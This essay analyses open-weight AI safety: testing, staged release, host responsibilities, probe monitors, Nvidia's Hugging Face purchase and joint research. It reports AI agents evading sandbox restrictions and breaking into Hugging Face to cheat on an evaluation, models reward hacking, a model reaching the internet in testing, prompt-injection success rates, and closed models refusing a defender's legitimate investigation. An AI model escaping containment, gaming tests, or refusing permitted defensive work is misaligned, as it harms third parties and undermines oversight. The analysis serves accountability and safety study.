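Two developers can both say they have tested the worst case and mean very different things. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user. Ordinary users rely on tools others have made, and skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine. Professional teams can fully retrain the model and build agents around it, and the best-resourced actors have computing power comparable to the developer's own.

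Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He wants developers to specify these before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Otherwise a company could choose a weak attacker after seeing the results. A model might pass against a novice with a week but fail against a professional team with a year.

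Testing an open-weight model only for misuse by novices isn't enough, even if novices are the main worry. As Tse and colleagues explain, a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered model for anyone to download. They add that the largest models require substantial computing power and expertise, so their risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This offers some protection for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, but that protection will weaken as hardware gets cheaper and developers make smaller models with the same abilities.

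### Testing the model as most people will use it

Most users never modify a model's weights, so developers also owe them a test of the model as released. The non-profit SaferAI compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind them on cyber and biological tasks, but refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks that could have harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark.

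Because the benchmark was unfinished, the comparison is stronger evidence about safeguards than about cyber ability. Refusals would not have stopped a skilled attacker from using GLM-5.2, and too many would have annoyed legitimate security researchers. Still, refusing nothing at all is hard to defend, because some refusals would have taken Z.ai little effort and discouraged people who don't know how to remove them.

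Government evaluators found a similar weakness in Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. It did poorly on the hardest ones, failing all 41 tasks that involved taking control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the most capable comparison models succeeded on an average of 20. That result offered some reassurance, but three months after Kimi K3, Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro, which scored 95% on another cyber benchmark, up from 58%. Tse and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the training method or the tools a model can use.

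A badly tested model can also harm honest users. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a comparison across 17 benchmarks that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. One test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Attacks succeeded in 94.3% of cases against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and in 2.3% against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. A business that runs Nemotron on its own machines has no AI lab blocking such attacks for it, so it depends heavily on the safeguards Nvidia built into the weights.

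Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the models that reward hacked most often, meaning they exploited loopholes in a task to get a good score. But some closed models also did it often. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 50.9% and 62.8% of scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also closed, did it in 0.8%. These results depend more on how carefully a company trains its models than on whether it releases their weights.

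### Marginal risk and tiered release

After testing a model, the developer must decide whether to publish it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that decisions about openness should depend on marginal risk. OpenAI applied this idea to gpt-oss by asking whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, and concluded that it would not. On most of the evaluations, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the deliberately altered gpt-oss.

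Judging releases by marginal risk can let danger accumulate, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers may publish any model that is up to 5% more dangerous than the best one available. Each release would seem to add little danger, but 15 releases at that limit would double it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

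The result also depends on which models the developer compares against. OpenAI could block dangerous requests to o3 and ban customers, so an open-weight model with the same score adds more risk than o3. Comparing it with other open-weight models is fairer, if the developer has put equal effort into altering each one. Zhang notes that such shared baselines are often hard to establish.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer a tiered approach, in which a developer must show that a model is safe enough for the intended degree of openness. More capable models would face stricter conditions. In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they suggest that some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. They criticise OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss for being "based on a moving target" and lacking external oversight. Within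 weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

Fixed tiers would stop the gradual drift, but nobody has agreed where to put the boundaries. Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, so requiring developers to demonstrate safety could block almost any powerful model. And if only some developers respect the tiers, the careful ones will lose users to careless rivals without making anyone safer.

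Tse and colleagues combine the two approaches. They sort models into three zones, using "red lines" for outcomes they consider unacceptable in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified copies | Full publication |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosts take extra measures | Staged, or limited to vetted users |
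| Red | The model crosses a red line | None until a new evaluation |

To place a model, the developer considers where people might use it, who might misuse it, and what it could do after modification. It weighs these against society's ability to cope, including how quickly organisations can repair security flaws. Tse and colleagues want an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, and they give no numbers. This makes the method flexible but easy to skew, especially if the developer is impatient to publish.

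The yellow zone is the most difficult part of the scheme. Full publication ends the vetting and monitoring that made the risk tolerable, so a yellow model should not become public just because time has passed. Something else has to change first, such as new tests showing that the model belongs in the green zone, or defenders using the delay to fix the flaws it can find.

A workable rule would set fixed tiers, with an exception for models that add little marginal risk. A developer whose model fails a tier could still publish it if an equally capable model were already available for download. The developer would have to name that model, modify both models in the same way and publish the comparison. It would also have to compare its model with those available on a fixed earlier date, such as the start of the previous year, so that small increases in risk could not add up unnoticed.

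### What a staged release achieves

GLM-5.3 is Tse and colleagues' main example of a staged release. By their account, selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access through an API. Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This was an improvement on the release of GLM-5.2, but Anthropic's tests showed that the weeks of extra testing did not produce strong safeguards. The delay was probably more useful for warning defenders than for improving the model.

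Moonshot also offered K3.1 Pro through its app and API first, and published the weights 12 days later. Such a delay doesn't prove that a company is doing safety work. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the research firm RedMonk found that delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights have grown longer, and that the reasons are shifting from safety reviews to commercial decisions. A company can earn more from its API while nobody else can run the model. A developer that wants credit for a staged release should therefore publish what it tested during the delay and what it changed as a result.

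Staged release is most informative when outsiders can modify the model while the developer can still monitor what they do. Casper and colleagues discuss offering fine-tuning through an API as a step towards full release. They expect a developer that does this to leave the training data largely unrestricted, because it wants to see how people would misuse the weights. A closed laboratory should restrict the training data in its fine-tuning service, because a harmful customer there is a problem rather than a source of information.

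### Documenting the model and following the copies

Documentation matters more for an open-weight model because other businesses take over some of the developer's work. They need to know which tests the developer ran, what kind of attacker it assumed, what data it removed and which dangers remain. Tse and colleagues also recommend publishing a safety classifier with the weights. Anyone can switch it off, but it saves honest businesses from having to build their own.

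The developer should also warn customers that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A bank that trains a model on its own customer letters may not think to repeat the safety tests. A short set of tests to run after fine-tuning would help the bank more than a long report on the original model.

Licence terms are a poor substitute for these measures. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese developers used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. A licence may help a developer take a known company to court, but it won't deter a criminal who downloads the model anonymously.

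After release, a developer can still learn something about how people use the model by looking through modified copies on public repositories, studying attempted misuse on its own API and inviting reports of incidents. It can also watermark the weights before release so that investigators can recognise later copies, although a determined user may be able to remove the watermark. There are too many copies and versions to monitor them all. Casper and colleagues report that people download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, and Özcan and colleagues counted hundreds of versions without safeguards.

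It would be unfair to hold a developer responsible for monitoring private copies of its model, so inference providers have to do some of the monitoring. But if the developer learns that a published model is more dangerous than expected, it owes hosts and likely victims a prompt warning and a corrected version. It should also use what it learned when deciding on the next release.

### Whether small developers could keep up

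One objection is that these duties would leave open-weight models to rich companies. A large developer can spread the cost of a testing team over many products, while a university might release one model a year. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that closed, open-weight and open-source models have complementary roles, and that an AI industry weak in any of them is deficient. Nvidia's open letter also warns that dependence on a few closed models weakens competition. Testing rules that drove out small developers could reduce the outside scrutiny that makes open-weight models valuable for safety.

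The usual reply is that duties should grow with a model's capability. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that surpass the best closed models. They recommend standard evaluations for open-weight models about level with the best closed models, and only simplified evaluations for those well below. This would exempt most universities from nearly all the expensive work.

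Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, apply a similar idea to individual tests. They want evaluations to provide useful information about risk without an excessive burden. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* explains that the burden includes computing power, staff time and disruption to a release. A burdensome test could be justified if the possible harm were large enough, but a test that gave a regulator almost no useful information would not meet this standard even if it imposed little burden.

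Some duties are cheap in any case. Developer D in the earlier example had a budget of 5. If D spent all of it on training, filtering at the rate in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 0.05. O'Brien and colleagues have published their code and models, so D would not have to invent the method. Testing the worst case is much more expensive because D would need biologists, security experts and enough computing power to imitate a strong attacker.

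These duties should depend more on a model's capability than on the size of the company, because a small company can produce a very dangerous model by fine-tuning someone else's. Such a company should test what it changed and rely on the original developer's results for the rest. If those results don't exist, it has a good reason to build on a different model.

Tse and colleagues measure capability against the best closed models. Those models keep improving, so a model well below them in 2028 may be more dangerous than anything available today. The light duties should therefore apply to models that are weak in absolute terms, such as those that fail a fixed set of tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

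Even with these adjustments, some small developers would have to keep a powerful model private because they could not afford to test it. That is a real drawback, but otherwise they could permanently release a model without knowing what it can do. Government testers could help by running the expensive evaluations for free. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a different way to keep open-weight models available. Large American laboratories would be protected from competition law when they cooperate on security, and in return they would regularly publish capable models that had passed independent risk evaluations.

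### What Chinese developers do and have promised

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these duties would achieve little if Chinese developers ignored them. Their record in 2025 was poor. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3 family, though it also lists none for Grok 1, from the American company xAI. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in 2026.

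Chinese rules have given developers little reason to do better. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says they target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. Tse and colleagues mention one exception, guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee that asks open-source developers and communities to disclose risks and specify prohibited uses. The American government has not made up for these weak rules. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, its voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, both Chinese and American.

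The framework that Z.ai's staff helped to write in November 2026 is therefore a considerable step. It describes filtering as one of the most durable defences and worst-case testing as necessary before release. It also recommends giving auditors full access to the weights and setting a lower threshold for danger for open-weight models than for closed ones. These positions are close to those of AISI and of Casper, who gave feedback on the framework. Western critics can no longer assume that Chinese developers reject such precautions altogether.

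The framework is still a set of recommendations rather than a promise. It contains no numerical limits and no date by which Z.ai will follow it, and it does not specify who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm. It also omits the risk that people could lose control of an AI system, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk. That is a fair reason to leave the risk out of a comparison between open and closed models, but Z.ai should still test for it, as should any developer of models this capable.

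Moonshot and Alibaba did not contribute to the framework, so even full compliance by Z.ai would cover only one of the leading Chinese developers. The next major GLM release will be a fair test of whether Z.ai complies. Its staff have publicly endorsed worst-case testing, so the company would find it hard to justify publishing the weights without the results.

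## What hosts can take on, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Other businesses will store the files for Z.ai's next model and run it for paying customers, whatever Z.ai publishes with it. These hosts did not choose the training data, and they can't restore a safeguard that someone has trained away. But they deal directly with users, which an open-weight developer mostly stops doing once the weights are public. How much responsibility hosts can take on depends on whether they store models or run them.

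### What a repository controls

Hugging Face, the best-known repository, holds more than 3 million models. Over 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it, according to Nvidia, which has agreed to buy it. Hugging Face decides what information appears beside each model, which files it accepts, who may download them and which ones it takes down.

The information is the easiest of these to improve. A repository can require anyone who uploads a modified model to name the original, describe the changes and list any safety tests they repeated. A business choosing between two copies of a model could then see that one no longer refuses harmful requests. Some uploaders will lie, but others advertise that they have removed a model's safeguards, because their users want them removed.

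Checking files is harder. Repositories scan uploads for malware because attackers sometimes post files disguised as popular models to steal passwords from people who open them. But a file without malware can still contain a model that gives instructions for making a poison. Someone has to run the model to find that out. If a basic safety test cost $50, testing 3 million models would cost $150 million, about what Hugging Face earns in a year, based on the figure in Estrada (2026). A repository could reasonably test only the most popular models and altered copies of the most capable ones.

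A repository can also make users identify themselves or wait for approval before they download a model. This suits a model that only vetted researchers should have, but any one of them could post a copy elsewhere.

Removal has a similar weakness. A repository can take down a model and record a digital fingerprint of its files to block anyone from uploading them again. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the repository would have to compare the weights themselves to recognise an altered copy. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Removal is still worthwhile because, as AISI points out, it slows the spread of a harmful model.

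### What an inference provider controls

An inference provider has more power because the model runs on its machines. The provider knows who is paying, can limit or close an account, and can check requests and answers as they pass through. It also chooses which models to offer and can add filters that the developer left out.

These powers matter most when a model's own safeguards are weak, as Kimi K3's were in government tests. An inference provider's monitor may then be the first effective barrier a malicious customer meets. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with the company. Moonshot could add safety terms to that agreement, including a requirement to run such a monitor. Companies that use the model only internally don't have to sign the agreement.

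Logs help in investigating misuse, but many customers don't want a provider to keep them. Baseten, an inference provider, announced in November 2026 that it would offer GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and other open-weight models through Microsoft's Foundry service without storing any prompts or responses. A hospital has good reasons to want that, but an investigator looking into a customer's activity a month later would have no text to read. A fair compromise might be to check sessions while they run, keep a record of the alerts, and save the text only when a session triggers a serious alert. The provider would have to tell customers about this exception in advance.

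One business can do some of both jobs. Hugging Face also passes users' requests to Baseten and other inference providers, so it could refuse to pass them to a provider that doesn't monitor at all.

None of this applies to a model that someone runs privately. The repository may have a record of the download, but it can't monitor how the model is used afterward. A cloud company that rents out bare servers knows who pays the bill but doesn't normally see the prompts. Hosts can therefore make misuse harder for people who lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves. This is worth doing for very large models but achieves much less for small ones.

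### Monitors that read a model's internal signals

A provider could have a second language model read every session, but a model as large as the first could roughly double the cost of running the service. A probe is much cheaper because it is a small program that reads the monitored model's activations, which the provider's machines have to compute anyway. Any provider that runs an open-weight model can add a probe without asking the developer, whereas outsiders can't attach one to a closed model.

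Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking. The researchers started with simple artificial examples of code. As in Goodfire's study of OLMo 2, they subtracted one set of average activations from another, here for examples with and without cheating, to get a direction, *v*. In its simplest form, a probe gives new activations *a* the score

score = *v* · *a*

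and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for passages of ordinary web text that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, which suggests that the direction represents something broader than cheating in code.

Goodfire tested Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The definition was broad and included copying a memorised solution. The probes also caught cases that language models missed when reading the tested models' reasoning. This matters because newer models seem better able to control what they write in their reasoning.

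In October 2026 Goodfire's monitors became available on Baseten. Press accounts disagree about their accuracy. Some give a detection rate of 93% with 5.5% false alarms, and others give 94% with 8.7%. The difference could come from the choice of threshold, because lowering it catches more harmful sessions and also flags more harmless ones. Either pair looks impressive until one considers how rare harmful sessions probably are. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 sessions are harmful:

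| | 93% caught, 5.5% false alarms | 94% caught, 8.7% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged, out of 100 | 93 | 94 |
| Harmless sessions flagged, out of 99,900 | 5,495 | 8,691 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1.7% | 1.1% |

At least 98 of every 100 flags would be mistakes. A provider that closed an account after each one would soon have few customers left. Security researchers would probably be among the first to lose their accounts, because their work looks much like an attacker's.

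A better use of the probe is to select sessions for closer review. With the first pair of figures, it would flag 5,588 sessions, under 6% of the total and few enough for a large model to read. If that model confirmed 90% of the real cases and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, staff would have about 84 harmful sessions and 55 harmless ones to review. However, the second check would have to make different mistakes from the first. If both flagged the same harmless security work, many more false alarms would get through.

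The tolerable number of false alarms also depends on what happens after one. A laboratory that pauses an experiment for half an hour loses some computing time, while cutting off a company that is under attack could do that company serious harm. Hugging Face was close to the second situation in July.

### What happened in July

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (the keys and passwords its services use). Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and it found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

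The agents behind the intrusion were OpenAI's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit a software flaw. For 198 of the tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Agents that were stuck got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, shared what they found with one another, and searched other companies' systems for solutions. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among those 198.

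The agents broke in to cheat on a test, although most of them already had the answer it required. They had read about a published version of the grading system that also checked how a model had found its answer, and they carried on because they expected to fail that check. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

Press reports are often unclear about which model did what. An internal research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI's first notice (2026) called it a "pre-release" model, but a later update explained that OpenAI had never intended to release it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) distinguishes both from a third model,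 related to GPT-6 Astra, which gained administrator access at OpenAI in another test. The intrusion happened during an evaluation, not during training as some accounts say, although the models had begun to get around their restrictions in training runs in May and June.

The dates matter for deciding who owed what:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
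| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security staff open an incident, fix the known problems and later let testing resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
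| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Hugging Face had meanwhile been working out what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried using leading closed models through their APIs, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials, which appeared throughout the records, from leaving the company.

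### Who owed what

The four grounds of responsibility (control, contribution, capacity and benefit) agree about some of the duties in this case and disagree about others.

| Duty | Control | Contribution | Capacity | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing the models | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which wanted the test results |
| Giving notice | OpenAI about its agents; Hugging Face about its systems | OpenAI | Both, once each knew its part | OpenAI |
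| Helping the investigation | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Closed laboratories with the strongest models | Companies that learn from the findings |
| Repairing the damage | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face for the work, OpenAI for the money | OpenAI |

Responsibility for containment is easy to assign, because OpenAI ran the models, designed the test and was the only party that could have stopped it before the agents reached anyone else. OpenAI can fairly say that the agents used software flaws nobody knew about. But it had not monitored the agents' written reasoning during these tests, as it did for much of its other work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

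OpenAI also can't claim that the danger was unforeseeable, since one of its own teams had noticed part of the behaviour in May. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, argues in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the whole industry knew this could happen and failed to take basic measures. He mentions similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and AISI. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not shown how badly its models could behave in such tests.

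The same duty applies to anyone who tests an open-weight model. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3 when the model reached the internet, which the company says it did not intend. The test used Inspect, a free tool from AISI. AISI rejected the company's account and replied that users are responsible for configuring the tool. If responsibility follows control, AISI has the stronger case, provided its instructions were clear. Moonshot wasn't running the test and could not have stopped it.

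Whether the companies gave proper notice is harder to judge. OpenAI acted quickly once it had identified its agents, making its role public within about a day. But Hugging Face spent ten days after the break-in without knowing who was responsible, because OpenAI didn't know either. OpenAI's first duty was therefore to detect what its agents had done, and its duty to tell anyone came after that. It also owed notice to others, since the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face met its own duty fairly well by publishing a disclosure before it knew the full story, advising users to replace their access keys and reporting the break-in to the police.

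Other companies that run agents needed to know how the containment had failed. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out about five weeks after the first notice. That delay is understandable for a complete account, but a short warning about the kind of behaviour to look for could have gone out in early July, or even in May. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act might not have required such a warning. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill names the incident as an example but requires reporting only of events outside structured testing.

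The grounds for responsibility differ most on the duty to help. OpenAI owed help because it had caused the problem, and it has since helped with the investigation and admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cyber defenders. But when Hugging Face most needed a capable model, nobody knew that OpenAI was involved. Anthropic had contributed nothing to the intrusion, so its duty to help rests only on its ability to do so. That duty would be light if it meant approving major hosts, hospitals and security firms in advance to use a less restricted model in an emergency. It would be unreasonable to expect a laboratory to verify a stranger's story on a Saturday night during an attack.

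Hugging Face had to do most of the repair work itself, since only it could rebuild its servers and close the flaws in how it handled uploaded data. It also improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. But OpenAI should cover what the intrusion cost Hugging Face, as the careless teenager in Collins's example pays the medical bill. The actions OpenAI listed in July were technical and did not include payment.

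OpenAI has also made changes that slow its own work. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. After one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

### What each side can take from the case

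Supporters of open-weight models can cite Hugging Face as a good example of a defender who needed one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on a test of developing exploits, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Developing an exploit is a different task from reading logs, but the gap suggests that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 because it was available rather than because it was better. In an emergency, a weaker model is still more useful if the stronger ones refuse to help. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before anything goes wrong.

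The example doesn't prove that publishing weights makes the world safer on balance. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it didn't refuse, and in SaferAI's tests it didn't refuse attackers' requests either. Hugging Face also has the hardware and expertise to run a large model at short notice, which a small hospital would lack. Approving defenders in advance might have solved the same problem without open weights. Hugging Face wrote that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

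The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stresses that Hugging Face used a Chinese model only after trying American ones. An American ban on Chinese open-weight models would have removed the option Hugging Face chose. But a comparable American open-weight model might have done just as well, so the case is stronger evidence for having such models than for relying on Chinese ones.

Supporters of closed models can point out that OpenAI was able to stop its tests, deactivate Internal Model 1 and encrypt its weights. If those weights had been public, nobody could have withdrawn them. OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. This is good evidence that safeguards around a model can work well, although OpenAI devised the measurement after the incident and so knew what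 to look for.

But the attacker was a closed laboratory's own model, running on the laboratory's servers. Keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face, because the ability to monitor and stop a model helps only when somebody uses it. The intrusion therefore does not show that open-weight models are dangerous. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, concluded more broadly that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. The intrusion partly supports this view, since Hugging Face detected the agents before OpenAI realised what they were doing. However, the fullest explanation came from records that only OpenAI had.

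### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, seven weeks after the intrusion became public, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Estrada calculates that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, so Nvidia is presumably paying more for the company's central position in open-weight AI than for its current business.

The deal has not closed. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may not lead to any action.

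Hugging Face always had commercial owners, so it was never neutral in that sense. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chip competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm had invested in its most recent funding round. With several rivals holding shares, none could turn the platform to its own advantage as easily as a single owner could. Delangue seems to have shared this worry. According to HotHardware's *It's Official*, he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, writes that Delangue approached him about the sale.

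Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will support models from every developer and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could keep these promises and still favour itself in less obvious ways. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) mentions the concern that models on the site could run fastest on Nvidia's hardware. That would be a problem for competition but have little direct effect on safety.

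For safety, the greater concern is that Nvidia, as the repository's owner, would be checking its own models. It has published more than 500 on Hugging Face and is the site's largest contributor. If the site began to display warnings on models that fail a safety test, one of the first might belong on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which did very badly in Gray Swan's prompt injection test. Nvidia also profits from the wide use of open-weight models, so it would have reasons to avoid warnings and removals even if it treated every developer equally.

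Nvidia, however, is the world's most valuable company, and a safety test that would use up all of Hugging Face's revenue would be a minor expense for it. Nvidia lists safety and model evaluation among the things it could improve. If responsibility depends on capacity and benefit, the purchase would greatly increase what people can reasonably ask of the repository, including tests of the most downloaded models and staff to investigate altered copies.

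A commercially owned repository can probably be neutral enough for this work if outsiders can check how it treats its owner. The repository should publish its rules for warnings and removals, apply the same tests to every developer, and keep a public list of what it has taken down and why. An independent tester should assess Nvidia's own models, because few people would trust a clean result from Nvidia's subsidiary. Nvidia's announcement includes none of these commitments, and they would be easier to obtain before the deal closes than afterwards.

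Competitors could also leave. The Indian Express draws a parallel with OpenAI, which decided to withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company. Leaving a repository is easy in one respect, since anyone may copy published weights to another site if the licence allows it. This limits how badly an owner can behave. But if developers spread across several repositories, altered copies would be harder to trace, and a model that one site had removed could stay available on another. The repositories would then need to share a list of harmful models and agree on who could add to it.

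## Setting up joint research between companies and open platforms

Repositories could agree on a shared list of harmful models fairly quickly, but developing a new safeguard together takes much longer and exposes more of each company's secrets. The durable safeguard in the four-developer example needs a closed laboratory's money and computing power, an open-weight developer's models, and outsiders who will try to break the result. Several partnerships already bring such companies together. Most have produced tools or exchanged information privately, and few have published joint findings on making open-weight models safer.

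### Which problem to work on

Partners do better when they study a narrow question. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous tasks, but judged OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions on some tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. Each company knew it had to give the other access to a few models. But the exercise covered only closed models, so it did not test safeguards that have to survive retraining.

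In September 2026, Hugging Face, Goodfire and Base Labs, the research arm of the inference provider Baseten, announced a broad partnership on the safety of open-weight models. Base Labs' *Our research agenda* includes a plan to build a "safety stack" for open models that would deal with hidden trigger words and censorship. These faults concern honest businesses that run someone else's model. The agenda doesn't mention malicious users who retrain the weights, and it gives no delivery dates.

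By the end of November, Base Labs had listed six publications, on subjects such as reinforcement learning and memory caches, and none had a title about safety. The nearest thing to a result came in October, when Goodfire's monitors became available on Baseten, though an ordinary supplier could have arranged that without a research partnership. Three months is a short time to finish a study. Still, the founders promise in Base Labs' *A note from the lab* to set goalposts that they can't move until they have crossed them, and they could start with one for safety.

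The Open Secure AI Alliance is broader still. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026, three days after its open letter on open-weight models, to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists many contributions. Mistral released the weights of Shieldstral, a classifier that checks content for safety. Uber published key parts of a system that reconstructs what its agents did and why, in more than 200,000 sessions a day. Other members contributed tools for managing agents' permissions and scanning code for flaws.

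Some of this work is older than the Alliance, so it is hard to say how much the Alliance has added beyond putting the tools in one list. Microsoft, for example, first released PyRIT, its tool for automated attacks on models, in 2024. Nearly all of the tools sit outside the model, as filters, permissions or logs, so someone who runs the weights privately can leave them out. They are useful to a bank that wants to run agents safely, but they don't help develop the durable safeguard.

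### Who brings models, computing power, data and staff

The partners next have to decide what each will contribute. For their cross-tests, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other API access and relaxed some of the usual filters around their models. This took few resources and exposed few secrets, but it limited the research to what prompting can reveal. The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its commercial terms, though Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety tests. An agreement should separate research access from the partners' other business, so that a commercial dispute doesn't end an experiment.

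For GRAM, Anthropic supplied computing power to a team mostly from AE Studio. The same arrangement would suit many projects on tamper resistance, because the people with the best ideas often lack the hardware to test them on a large model.

In principle, Baseten, Hugging Face and Goodfire also complement one another well. Baseten has the machines and sees a wide range of customers' tasks, Hugging Face stores the models and their modified versions, and Goodfire can interpret a model's activations. Base Labs wants to use what Baseten learns about those tasks to build realistic benchmarks. The partners would need customers' permission for some of this, and services that don't store prompts or responses would have no text to share.

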